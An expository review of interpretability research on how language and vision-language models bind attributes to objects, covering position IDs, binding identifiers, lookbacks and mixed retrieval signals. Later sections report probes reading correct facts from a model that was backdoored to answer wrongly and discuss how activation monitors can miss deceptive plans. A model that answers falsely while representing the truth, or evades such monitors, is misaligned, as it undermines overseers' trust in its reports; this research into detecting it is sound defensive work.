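In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, matches features to objects when it succeeds. The model completed descriptions of coloured shapes in two stages. In layers 18 to 21, some attention heads computed the location of the next object to describe. In layers 21 to 27, other heads used that location to retrieve the object's colour and shape from the image patches. Assouel and colleagues call the location code a position ID because it labels an object without describing it.

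They tested this account by editing the keys that the retrieval heads match against. Over many images, they averaged the difference between the keys of objects at location B and those at location A. They then added this difference to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. When asked for the colour of the object at A, the model gave the colour of the object at B, and the edit was 93% to 99% effective. If the model finds wheels by the location of their car, a similar edit for the two cars should make it report gold wheels for the red car.

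Position IDs were weaker when objects shared features, which could explain the errors that Campbell and colleagues observed. On a four-by-four grid, the model described the missing object correctly 79% of the time when the objects had distinct features and 59% when they shared them. Replacing the weak position ID with an average one from the distinct-feature images raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. The replacement supplied the correct location, so the remaining gap presumably arises when the model retrieves the features, or in other steps that the replacement did not affect.

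Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found that the location code comes mainly from the vision encoder. They showed models three squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square to the left or right of the middle one. They then swapped the location information of the two outer squares while keeping their colours in place. Swapping it only in the patches on the squares did not reliably change the answer, but swapping it across whole strips of the image, background included, changed the answer to the other outer square's colour. When they removed the encoder's location information, the language model rebuilt some of it in its middle layers.

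Strengthening the location code also corrected mistakes when Cui and colleagues asked two small models how objects in COCO photographs were arranged, such as whether one was to the left of another. Adding the location directions to every patch vector corrected 40% of Gemma-3-4b's errors and 54% of Qwen2-VL-2B's, while adding random directions corrected 10% and 13%. This shows that a weak location code causes spatial errors, but it is only indirect evidence about how models track which colour or wheel belongs to which object.

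Location is also an imperfect label for parts, because a wheel may be closer to a wheel of the next car than to the centre of its own car. The model would need some way to treat a whole region as one location.

### Why having all the patches is not enough

The attention probe that recovered 94.1% of the pairings had a separate trained query for each possible object. A vision-language model has to construct its query from the words of a question, and that query may match the wrong patches. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL represents a green L as similar to both green Ts and red Ls. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected if the model combined separate codes for colour and shape, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if it used a dedicated code for each combination. When the model searched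 for a target, it attended mainly to objects that shared one feature with the target.

A short calculation shows how this can defeat a model that has every patch. Suppose the query for a green L scores 2 on a green L and 1 on each red L or green T. With one target and 49 such distractors, the target's share of the attention is

*e*² / (*e*² + 49*e*) ≈ 5%

The remaining 95% of the attention weight retrieves a mixture of red, green, L and T, so the superposition catastrophe recurs in the attention step even though the patches were separate. If all the scores were five times as large, the target would get 75% of the weight. So better selection can solve the problem without any new information about the image.

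People search such displays by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to do something similar by writing out each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. They trained another copy to answer directly. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the test images contained more targets, which should make the task easier, only the model that listed the objects stayed accurate. The other model had apparently learned some regularity of the training images instead of how to search.

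The pointing model also counted 11 to 15 objects well after training on at most ten, while the direct model's accuracy fell to 0%. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the direct model was never rewarded in training for giving a number above ten. On photographs, both models did poorly even with the counts they had trained on.

Haputhanthri and colleagues studied attention in Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point to objects by writing their coordinates. As the model wrote each object's coordinates, attention in layer 19 centred on that object. When they replaced this attention pattern with the one for another object, the model wrote the other object's coordinates.

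Pointing could also help with parts. A model could list each wheel with its location and its car, then count the wheels on each car to find the one with three. But it would still have to decide which car each wheel was on, and these experiments didn't test that because their shapes had no parts.

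## Binding identifiers in language models

A language model that reads about objects has no image coordinates to tell them apart, so it needs some other kind of label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models attach matching labels to the words that belong together. They tested this on short passages such as:

Alice lives in the capital of France. Bob lives in the capital of Thailand.

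Suppose a passage says that Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. A model asked which city he lives in should answer "Bangkok". It can store in its weights that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand. But Bob's connection to Thailand holds only in this passage, so the model has to represent it in its activations.

According to the hypothesis, the activation vector at each name or country is the sum of a content vector, which represents the word, and an identifier vector, which marks the pair it belongs to:

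Alice + *i*₁, France + *j*₁, Bob + *i*₂, Thailand + *j*₂

Names and countries have different identifier vectors, but *i*₁ corresponds to *j*₁ and *i*₂ to *j*₂. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the identifier on "Bob" and retrieves the country with the corresponding one. The same vectors can serve for other names and countries because they don't describe Bob or Thailand. The identifiers resemble the roles in a tensor product, except that the network adds them to the fillers instead of multiplying the two.

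### Testing the hypothesis

In most of their experiments, Feng and Steinhardt used LLaMA-30B, a language model from Meta. They first transplanted activations from one passage to another. Suppose a second passage begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. The researchers replaced the activation at "France" with the one at "Italy", in every layer, and left the rest of the first passage unchanged. The model now favoured Rome when asked about Alice, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the activation at "Italy" had contained the name Carol, nothing would have linked it to Alice. It must have contained a more abstract label that also fitted Alice, as expected if the first pair in any passage gets *i*₁ and *j*₁. When the researchers transplanted the name as well, the model placed Carol in Rome and no longer gave a clear answer about Alice.

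Feng and Steinhardt also tested whether the model instead pairs each name with the nearest country. LLaMA applies position information each time attention compares two tokens, so they could change where an activation appeared to be without changing the activation itself. They gradually moved the two names until the names had swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country appeared later, regardless of whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treated this as a general bias and corrected for it when calculating accuracy.

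However, the researchers moved the activations after the model had read the passage. The test therefore shows that retrieval does not depend on where the words appear to be, but the identifiers could still come from the order in which the model first read the words.

The most direct test is to edit the identifiers. An identifier always comes with content, so the researchers could not observe one alone, but they could estimate the difference between two. They averaged the activations at the second country over 500 passages and subtracted the average at the first country. The countries varied from passage to passage, so their content cancelled out and left *j*₂ − *j*₁. Adding this difference to the activation at "France" and subtracting it from the one at "Thailand" should exchange their identifiers. The same method works for names.

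The table shows which identifier each word should have after each edit and how often the model still gave the answer that was correct for the original passage.

| Identifiers exchanged | Alice | Bob | France | Thailand | Correct for first person | Correct for second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 1% |
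| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. Adding the second edit to the first restored the match, and the correct answers came back. If the edits merely damaged the activations, making both should have done at least as much harm as making one. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

The model also used the edited pairings in further reasoning. In a harder task, the question listed the favourite colours of people in various cities and asked which colour Alice, for example, liked. The model had to work out her city first. LLaMA-65B was right 73% to 79% of the time without edits, 24% to 28% after one set of identifiers was swapped, and 71% to 77% after both were.

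### What the identifiers encode

Feng and Steinhardt next tested which vectors can serve as identifiers. Using the smaller LLaMA-13B, they removed the difference between the identifiers of two pairs, which reduced the model to guessing. They then added new vectors built by combining the differences between the identifiers of three pairs. Accuracy recovered when the vectors added to the two pairs were far enough apart, even if they lay outside the range of the original three. When the vectors were close together, accuracy stayed near 50%. The identifiers thus seem to occupy a continuous region of activation space, where pairs are easier to distinguish when their identifiers are further apart.

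Identifiers from one task also work in another. The researchers erased the identifiers in passages about three people and their capitals, and inserted differences they had measured in other kinds of passage.

| Source of the identifiers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People and capitals, one pair per sentence | 88% |
| People and capitals, with all the names first | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
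| Colours and shapes | 71% |
| People and short biographies | 47% |
| Random vectors | 31% |

Guessing would give 33%. The biographies were about a sentence long, which may explain the low score on them, since the method estimates an attribute's identifier from a single position. The result for colours and shapes suggests that a model uses much the same identifiers for objects as for people.

Feng and Steinhardt found that the edits worked in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and that they became more reliable as model size increased. Feng and Steinhardt take this as a counterexample to the common intuition that larger models are harder to interpret.

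Later studies suggest that the identifiers are closer to "first" and "second" than to arbitrary tags. The original passages could not distinguish these possibilities, because the pair labeled first was also mentioned first. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found directions that encode order of mention, and shifting an entity along them made the model give it an attribute from later in the list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, found that models also use a fact's place in that order to retrieve it when answering a question. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that entity tokens also carry non-positional binding signals, so the identifiers are not the only means of retrieval.

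### Binding without identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt also found a task in which a model did not use identifiers. They asked Tulu-13B, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, to classify film reviews by choosing a letter. One prompt began with the options "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and another swapped the letters. Copying only the activations at the ends of the options from one prompt into the other almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter.

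The copied positions had the same text in the same order in both prompts, so under the identifier hypothesis, copying their activations should have changed nothing. The model must instead have stored the letter itself at the end of each option, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites a more recent proposal that models find the answer's place in the list of options and then convert that place into a letter. This would make multiple choice less of an exception.

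With direct binding, the activation at "gold wheels" would contain a description of the blue car. As with tensor product roles based on colour, this works only if the cars have different descriptions.

### Why identifiers fail in a single sum

Adding identifiers to the features does not prevent the superposition catastrophe. Suppose a text describes the red car with steel wheels first and the blue car with gold wheels second. With *r*, *b*, *s* and *g* as before, the four activations add up to

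(*r* + *i*₁) + (*s* + *j*₁) + (*b* + *i*₂) + (*g* + *j*₂).

If the cars exchange wheels, the total is

(*r* + *i*₁) + (*g* + *j*₁) + (*b* + *i*₂) + (*s* + *j*₂).

Both totals equal *r* + *b* + *s* + *g* + *i*₁ + *i*₂ + *j*₁ + *j*₂. Each identifier contributes the same amount whatever it is attached to, so we cannot tell from the sum which wheels had *j*₁. With *n* cars, all *n*! pairings give the same total for any choice of identifiers.

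A network can still preserve the pairing by transforming each activation nonlinearly before adding. We can illustrate this by replacing the vectors for the wheels with single numbers: 1 for steel, 3 for gold, 10 for *j*₁ and 20 for *j*₂.

| | Steel first, gold second | Gold first, steel second |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 11 and 23 | 13 and 21 |
| Sum | 34 | 34 |
| Sum of squares | 650 | 610 |

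The squares differ because squaring a sum multiplies its terms together. The square of 1 + 10 contains the product of steel and the first identifier, which is what a tensor product would store. So a single vector can hold the pairing, but only if it contains more than a sum of contents and identifiers.

Additive identifiers work in a transformer because each token keeps its own vector and attention compares these vectors before combining them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes retrieval in two steps, drawing on an earlier analysis of attention. When the paper's 40-layer model is asked about Bob, it first retrieves the identifier from "Bob" in the passage, at around layer 15, and then uses it to find the matching attribute, at around layer 30.

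For a question about the red car, the first step would retrieve *i*₁. Suppose that attention then gives *j*₁ a score of 4 and *j*₂ a score of 0, and that the contents of the words do not affect the score. The wheels with *j*₁ receive

*e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + 1) ≈ 98%

of the weight. In the original scene the model retrieves 98% steel and 2% gold, and after the exchange it retrieves 98% gold and 2% steel. Attention still ends in a sum, but the weights now depend on which identifier each kind of wheel carries.

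A probe for binding has to compare individual tokens. If the activations followed the additive formula exactly, averaging the vectors of a whole passage would erase every pairing, even in a model that answered every question correctly.

### Reading facts from the activations

Feng and colleagues built such a method, which they call propositional probes. It extracts statements such as "Carol lives in Italy" from a model's activations without asking the model anything. They tested it on Tulu-2-13B with passages about two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method has three steps:

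1. Four linear probes, one for each category, examine every token and detect any name, country, occupation or food that it represents.
2. For each country, occupation or food, the method measures how well its token's identifier matches the identifier on each name.
3. It assigns the attribute to the name with the best match.

The second step is the difficult one, because a name and its attribute can have different identifier vectors. Feng and colleagues therefore looked for a matrix *H* that makes the product *i*ₖᵀ*Hj*ₗ large only when *k* = *l*. The quadratic probe for image patches also compares two tokens by multiplying their vectors.

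To find *H*, they moved the identifiers of two pairs to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess. They then shifted the two names in opposite directions, *x* and −*x*, and the two attributes in opposite directions, *y* and −*y*. If *x* and *y* correspond, the model can tell the pairs apart again, and the probability it gives to the correct answer, *F*(*x*, *y*), rises above one half. The matrix of second derivatives,

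*H* = ∂²*F* / ∂*x*∂*y*,

measures which directions on names work together with which directions on attributes.

The researchers computed *H* from passages about two people, but the 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough to exchange the pairings of any two people in passages about three. A subspace that they trained directly to exchange two pairs did not exchange the pairings of the second and third people. This suggests that *H* captures part of the model's general method, not just the two identifiers in the original passages.

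The researchers trained the probes only on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. They compared the extracted statements with those the model gave when questioned. The score is the number of statements that appear in both the method's output and the correct list, divided by the number that appear in at least one.

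| Passage | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Getting all six facts in a passage right was much harder. The probes did so for 55% of the stories and 26% of the translations, compared with 93% and 40% for questioning the model. Some errors came from the first step, because the probe for foods often failed on Spanish text. The binding subspace was still essential, since replacing it with a random one lowered the score on template sentences from 0.99 to 0.33, about the same as guessing whom each fact was about.

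The probes also depended partly on order. In one test, the passage introduced Alice and Bob, then stated the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in 44% of these passages. Assigning each country at random would succeed 25% of the time, and pairing names and countries by order alone would always fail. The subspace therefore seems to reflect both order and meaning. In 78% of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring the probes to assign the countries to different people raised accuracy to 76%.

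### When a model's answers are wrong

Feng and colleagues tested whether the probes would still find the correct facts when the model gave wrong answers. In one experiment, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the passage. In another, they imitated a backdoor by fine-tuning the model to answer incorrectly about Spanish text.

| Test | Propositional probes | Asking the model |
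|---|---|---|
| Template sentences, opposite answers | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories, opposite answers | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Spanish translations, opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish translations, backdoor | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The model evidently still represented most of the facts correctly when it answered wrongly. This is not very surprising, because giving the opposite of a correct answer generally requires working out the correct answer first. The backdoor training also targeted answers to questions, so it may have left how the model represented the passage largely unchanged. The tests do not show whether the probes would work on a model that had learned to deceive in some other way.

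A model can also form the wrong pairing in the first place. Feng and colleagues wrote passages that gave the occupation and gender of two people, some of which contradicted stereotypes. The probes were significantly less biased than the model's answers, but they still did worse on the passages that contradicted stereotypes. Bias therefore seems to affect both how the model binds the words and how it answers. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that a later method for finding binding information also works on such passages.

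Monitoring also depends on which part of the activations one reads. A recent proposal is to monitor the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of a model's activations that researchers can translate directly into words. But one cannot tell from the words "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" who plans to deceive whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace contains information about who does what to whom, using sentences in which one person acts on another. They varied the word order and grammar so that neither could be used to infer who acted on whom.

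In all three models tested, a linear probe identified who did what almost perfectly from the full activations, but at close to chance from the workspace. The probe did better on a random subspace of the same size than on the workspace. Removing the most active workspace directions specifically impaired binding in one model, so the workspace may sometimes matter for binding. Still, a monitor that read only the workspace could miss a pairing that the model represented elsewhere.

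### The two cars in a text

None of these experiments tested parts, so applying their results to the cars is an inference. In a text that describes the red car and its steel wheels first, "red car" would carry *i*₁ and "steel wheels" *j*₁, while "blue car" and "gold wheels" would carry *i*₂ and *j*₂. Swapping the identifiers on the two sets of wheels should make the model output that the red car has gold wheels.

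To answer which car has the gold wheels, the model must go from a part to its whole. Feng and Steinhardt tested a similar reversal with statements that linked a name, a country and a hobby, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". Their edits worked almost perfectly whichever of the three terms the question asked for, including when it gave the hobby and asked for the name. However, the two statements in each test shared one term, such as the country, so the model only had to match the other two.

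If the text adds that a steel wheel is missing, the model has to connect "steel" with the first identifier and then with the red car. The task about cities and favourite colours required similar steps. The model should also be able to handle two red cars, as long as the text distinguishes them by order. In the examples that Feng and colleagues plotted, "the former" and "the latter" carried the same binding information as the names they referred to.

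One label per car is still not enough to locate a missing bolt, so each wheel needs a second label, perhaps for its position. The vector for the front left wheel's token could contain the sum of the two labels, because it represents only that wheel. But if the model later added the four wheels' vectors into one vector for the whole car, the result would again fail to identify which wheel was missing a bolt.

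## How a language model finds the bound item in a long list

When a text describes only two cars, a model can easily keep the labels "first" and "second" apart. A text about twenty cars needs twenty labels, and those in the middle of the list tend to become hard to tell apart. Models partly make up for this with other cues, but those fail when the cars are too similar.

### Order as a direction

Dai and colleagues found their directions for order of mention using lists of seven boxes. One list began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They collected the activations at the name of the box in the question and looked for the directions along which the activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction arranged the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters.

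Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone. After two steps, it answered that the box contained the map. Its answer stayed the same after the third step, then skipped an object after the fourth. They explain that each place in the order covers a range of positions along the direction, so a step may stay within one range or jump over the next.

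The direction tracks the order of the items, not their distance from the start of the text. Adding filler words at the beginning moved every box further along, but values on the direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler. The direction also doesn't record whether two things belong together. When the researchers rewrote the texts to mention a box and an object near each other without linking them, the two still had strongly correlated values. Similarly, a red car and steel wheels on the ground nearby could both get the label "first", so the model would need something else to represent whether the wheels are on the car.

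### Pointers and addresses

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe how a question could reach the right label. They call the process a lookback:

1. The model gives an item a label for its place in the order.
2. It copies the label to a later token that holds information about the item. There the label serves as an address, and the information stored beside it is the payload.
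3. When a question mentions the item, the model copies the same label to the end of the question, where it serves as a pointer.
4. Attention compares the pointer with the addresses, and brings the payload from the matching token to the end of the question.

Their stories had two characters, who each filled a container with a drink. Answering a question took two lookbacks. The first used the labels of the character and the container to retrieve the drink's place in the order, such as "second drink". The second used that place to retrieve the word "coffee". For the two cars, the first lookback would lead from "blue car" to "second wheels", and the second from "second wheels" to "gold".

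To distinguish the pointer to the answer from the answer itself, the researchers ran Llama-3-70B on two stories. The first story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In the second, the correct answer was tea, which was mentioned first. The researchers copied the activation at the end of the second story's question into the run on the first story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both questions. Beer was the first drink in the first story, so the copied activation must have contained a pointer to the first drink and not yet the word "tea".

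With a lookback, the model leaves information at its source until a question requires it. If the text later changes the pairing, for instance by stating that the two cars exchange wheels, the model could relabel everything immediately, or keep the original labels and apply the exchange when it answers. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found evidence for the second option in four Gemma and Llama models. They told the models that a rabbit was in Box R and a sock was in Box S, then that the contents were swapped, and asked what was in Box R.

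In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock went directly from its original mention to the answer. Information about the boxes took effect mainly after the swap, and most strongly at the end of the question. The researchers then copied the attention pattern of one group of heads from a text whose answer was the first object in the list. This raised the score of the rabbit, the first object in the original text, by 6.79. In a control that changed the objects but kept their positions, the other text's answer gained only 0.26. These heads therefore seem to control which position the model reads from rather than directly determine the answer.

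In the car example, "gold wheels" would keep the blue car's label after the exchange, and a question about the red car would make the model switch from the red car's label to the blue car's. A monitor that matched parts to cars by their original labels would report the old arrangement, even though the model answered correctly.

### Position, word and pointer

Prakash and colleagues tested only two characters and two containers. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found that models combine three ways of retrieving an item from longer lists. All three give the same answer to an ordinary question, so the researchers designed pairs of texts for which their answers differ.

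| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

They copied the activation at the end of the second question into the run on the original text, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

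- In positional retrieval, it contains the place of the queried item. Ann comes second in the second text, so the model answers with the second item in the original, jam.
- In lexical retrieval, it contains the queried word. Ann loves ale in the original, so the model answers "ale".
- In reflexive retrieval, it contains a pointer to the answer word itself. That word is "pie", which also occurs in the original, so the model answers "pie".

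If the edit has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

These models need reflexive retrieval because their attention runs only backwards, even though they seem to need the answer already in order to point to it. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can take in the name Tim, but "Tim" cannot take in "tea", which the model has not yet read. To answer what Tim loves, the model can therefore search for a token marked with Tim's name and find "tea". It cannot answer who loves tea in the same way, because the "Tim" token contains no information about tea.

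When the model reads "tea", it copies a pointer to "Tim" to that word's position. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea", passes it to the end of the question and follows it to "Tim". "Which car has the gold wheels?" is the same kind of question if the text names each car before its wheels.

To check that the copied activation held a pointer and not the answer, the researchers changed the second text so that Ann loved cod, a food the original text never mentioned. Copying the activation no longer made the model give the second text's answer, as expected if the pointer had no "cod" to point to in the original text. Copying the activation one layer later did make the model answer "cod". So the model could name a food missing from the text, but it had not yet retrieved one at the earlier layer.

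### How the signals combine

The researchers tested nine Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and all ten tasks on two of the smaller ones. The lists mostly had twenty groups, each containing items such as a person, a kind of music and an instrument. Finding an item by its position worked well at the beginning and end of a list, but in the middle the models gave the exact item at the copied position only about 20% of the time.

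That figure understates the influence of position. Many of the remaining answers were items close to the copied position, so the signal was often blurred rather than absent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe it as a bell curve over the list, while the lexical and reflexive signals each favour a single item. If the three signals point to items *P*, *L* and *R*, the score of item *i* is

*Y*ᵢ = *w*_pos *N*(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *w*_lex [*i* = *L*] + *w*_ref [*i* = *R*]

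Here *N* is a bell curve centred on *P*, and its width σ depends on where *P* is in the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*_lex and *w*_ref also vary with the item's position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The researchers fitted this formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers after edits covering every combination of *P*, *L* and *R*. On combinations left out of the fitting, it reached about 95% agreement with the model's output probabilities, where 100% means identical distributions. A version with only an exact position scored 44%, below the 50% for treating all items as equally likely. A version with all three signals but an exact position scored 85%, so the blur in position is an important part of the account.

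Which of the other two signals matters depends on the answer's position in its group. When the answer came first, dropping the reflexive signal lowered agreement from 95% to 69%, while dropping the lexical signal made almost no difference. When the answer came last, dropping the lexical signal lowered agreement from 94% to 75%, and dropping the reflexive signal had little effect.

The signals also affect one another. When the lexical and positional signals pointed to nearby items, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional one weaker. When they pointed to distant items, neither changed. A reflexive signal that pointed close to the lexical one suppressed the lexical signal. The formula has no terms for these interactions but still fits well, so adding the three signals captures most of the behaviour. When the researchers made the positional signal agree with whichever other signal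 suited the question, the model consistently gave the item both signals indicated.

Another study, of individual attention heads, also supports the distinction between order and wording. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B lists of nine objects in boxes. In the queries and keys of the relevant heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and the queried object's identity nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some attention from one box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Part of the attention score remained unexplained.

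### Twenty cars in a row

In an example with made-up numbers, a text describes twenty cars, each with a different colour and different wheels, and a user asks a model about the tenth. The positional signal is a bell curve with a standard deviation of two places and a height of 3. Position alone gives the tenth car 25% of the probability and each of its neighbours about 18%. If the car's colour adds a lexical signal of 3, the tenth car's share rises to 87%. For the first car, a bell curve a quarter as wide would be four times as high, and position alone would give that car over 99%.

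A model can find the wheels of a given car even when other cars have the same wheels. If ten cars have steel wheels, the model can still answer "What wheels does the green car have?" because "green" occurs only once in the list. The difficulty arises when the model must find a car by its wheels and more than one car has them. Suppose the ninth and eleventh cars both have gold wheels, and the question is which car has the first gold set. The word "gold" fits both cars, so the model can only tell them apart by their order. If "gold" adds 3 to both scores in the example above, the ninth car gets 69% and the eleventh 21%. If the second gold set is on the nineteenth car instead, the shares are 84% and 4%. Errors should therefore be most common between cars that have the same wheels and appear close together in the text.

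Reflexive retrieval could fail even earlier. Each mention of "gold" would carry a pointer to a different car, so when the word appeared in the question, the model might retrieve a mixture of the two pointers. A missing wheel could help if the text says the green car has *three* steel wheels, because "three" would then fit only one car.

The experiments with twenty groups support the first part of this example, but not its numbers, which are invented. They did not test wheels or other parts of objects, and no list repeated an item. The part about shared wheels is an inference from the formula.

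### Several owners for one word

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) ran the closest test of a shared part. They gave models sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by one in which Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks, and then asked questions such as what Bob prepares. The model has to link the single word "food" to both people, much as it would have to link "steel wheels" to both cars in "the red car has and the blue car needs steel wheels".

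Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, and several much larger open models regularly gave wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. When each pairing had its own word in a separate sentence, most models were almost perfect, so the difficulty comes from the shared word, not the number of facts. Bogdan and Lindsey do not know how the successful models solve the task. The models might hold both pairings at one token or spread them over neighbouring tokens.

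A token can contain information about two entities without the model being able to retrieve both. In lists of people, Bogdan and Lindsey could read the previous person's trait from the current person's tokens, which encoded it in its own set of directions. Editing these copies did not change the model's answer about who was tall, but editing the tall person's own tokens did. The copies did help the model judge whether neighbouring people had conflicting traits.

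### Models that rely less on position

The balance between the signals depends on how a model encodes position. Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Some newer models handle position differently in different layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the editing experiment on 22 models, using lists of twenty items and 29 versions of the tasks.

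Position was the strongest of the three signals in all thirteen models with uniform rotary encoding, but either the lexical or the reflexive signal was stronger in all nine newer designs. Among answers that one of the three signals could explain, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model. The two groups' percentages nearly meet between these values, so the groups differ only in degree.

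These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that other researchers had trained in the same way. The first uses rotary encoding and unrestricted attention in every layer. In the second, half the layers attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. The third is like the second but has no rotary encoding in the layers that can attend to the whole text. The table gives percentages for the versions trained on texts of 16,000 tokens.

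| Test | Rotary, full attention | Rotary, half the layers local | Rotary in local layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers explained by position | 17.6 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Answers explained by the queried word | 56.6 | 46.6 | 68.6 |
| Probe identifies an item's place among twenty | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Retrieves all values stored under one key | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Picks one of four keys with no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
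| Picks one of four keys that share two of their four words | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

Removing the positional encoding from the long-range layers made it harder for the model to tell what order items came in, so it relied more on wording to retrieve them. The third model became much better at collecting everything relevant to a key, but worse at choosing between similar keys. This suggests that it would be good at listing all the wheels on a car, but bad at answering a question about one of several red cars that differ only in their roofs.

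The explanation may not cover all newer designs. Gemma-3, for example, keeps rotary encoding in every layer and changes only how quickly the angles turn. The experiments on the three small models did not test this change.

### Errors in long texts

Longer lists usually make longer texts, so the blur could come from the number of items or from the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to shorter lists until the texts were as long as those with twenty groups. The results stayed close to those for the same lists without filler, so the number of items mattered more than the number of words.

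Spreading about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups weakened the lexical signal and almost eliminated the positional signal in the first half of the list, except in the first group. The researchers suggest that this could explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

Other evidence suggests that models often choose the wrong item. In a test with competing variables, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) attributes 65% to 100% of errors, depending on the model and distance, to picking the wrong candidate after the model had begun to answer. Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly at a distance of 1,024 tokens. Repeating the correct pairing every 128 tokens raised this to 399. The repetition may have refreshed the label or simply put a copy nearby, so the result does not show which signal had failed.

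Blurred positions may also cause interference when a text removes an object. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when a text removed an object from one box, the drop in that object's score also affected questions about unrelated boxes. The effect varied with the box's place in the list. Two worked examples in the prompt almost eliminated this variation, which suggests that a model may track the same list differently depending on what comes before it. If models track wheels the way they track the contents of boxes, removing a wheel from one car could make a model less likely to report that wheel on another.

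## Several attributes for each entity: a grid of entity and relation

Cars have doors and engines as well as wheels. If a text describes all of these and a model gives every part of the red car the label "first", that label fits the wheels, the doors and the engine equally well. To answer a question about the wheels, the model also needs a way to tell one relation from another.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, who had earlier found directions for order of mention, studied this problem in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. Their texts describe three entities with four relations each. In one set, the entities are products such as a boot, a radio and a chair, and the text names the countries that manufacture, design, import and ban each one. The twelve attributes are all different countries, so a country's name alone does not show which relation it belongs to.

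The researchers assign each attribute two numbers. The entity index gives the order in which the text introduces the entities, and the relation index does the same for the relations. Applied to the two cars, with some extra materials added for illustration, the scheme looks like this:

| | Wheels (relation 1) | Doors (relation 2) | Engine (relation 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car (entity 1) | steel (1, 1) | tin (1, 2) | iron (1, 3) |
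| Blue car (entity 2) | gold (2, 1) | brass (2, 2) | bronze (2, 3) |

If the cars exchange wheels, gold moves to (1, 1) and steel to (2, 1), while the doors and engines keep their places.

### Finding the grid

To test whether models contain such a table, the researchers collected the activation vector at each attribute and looked for directions that predict both indices. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which the activations and the indices vary together most strongly. The more familiar principal component analysis finds the directions where the activations vary most, even if that variation is unrelated to the indices.

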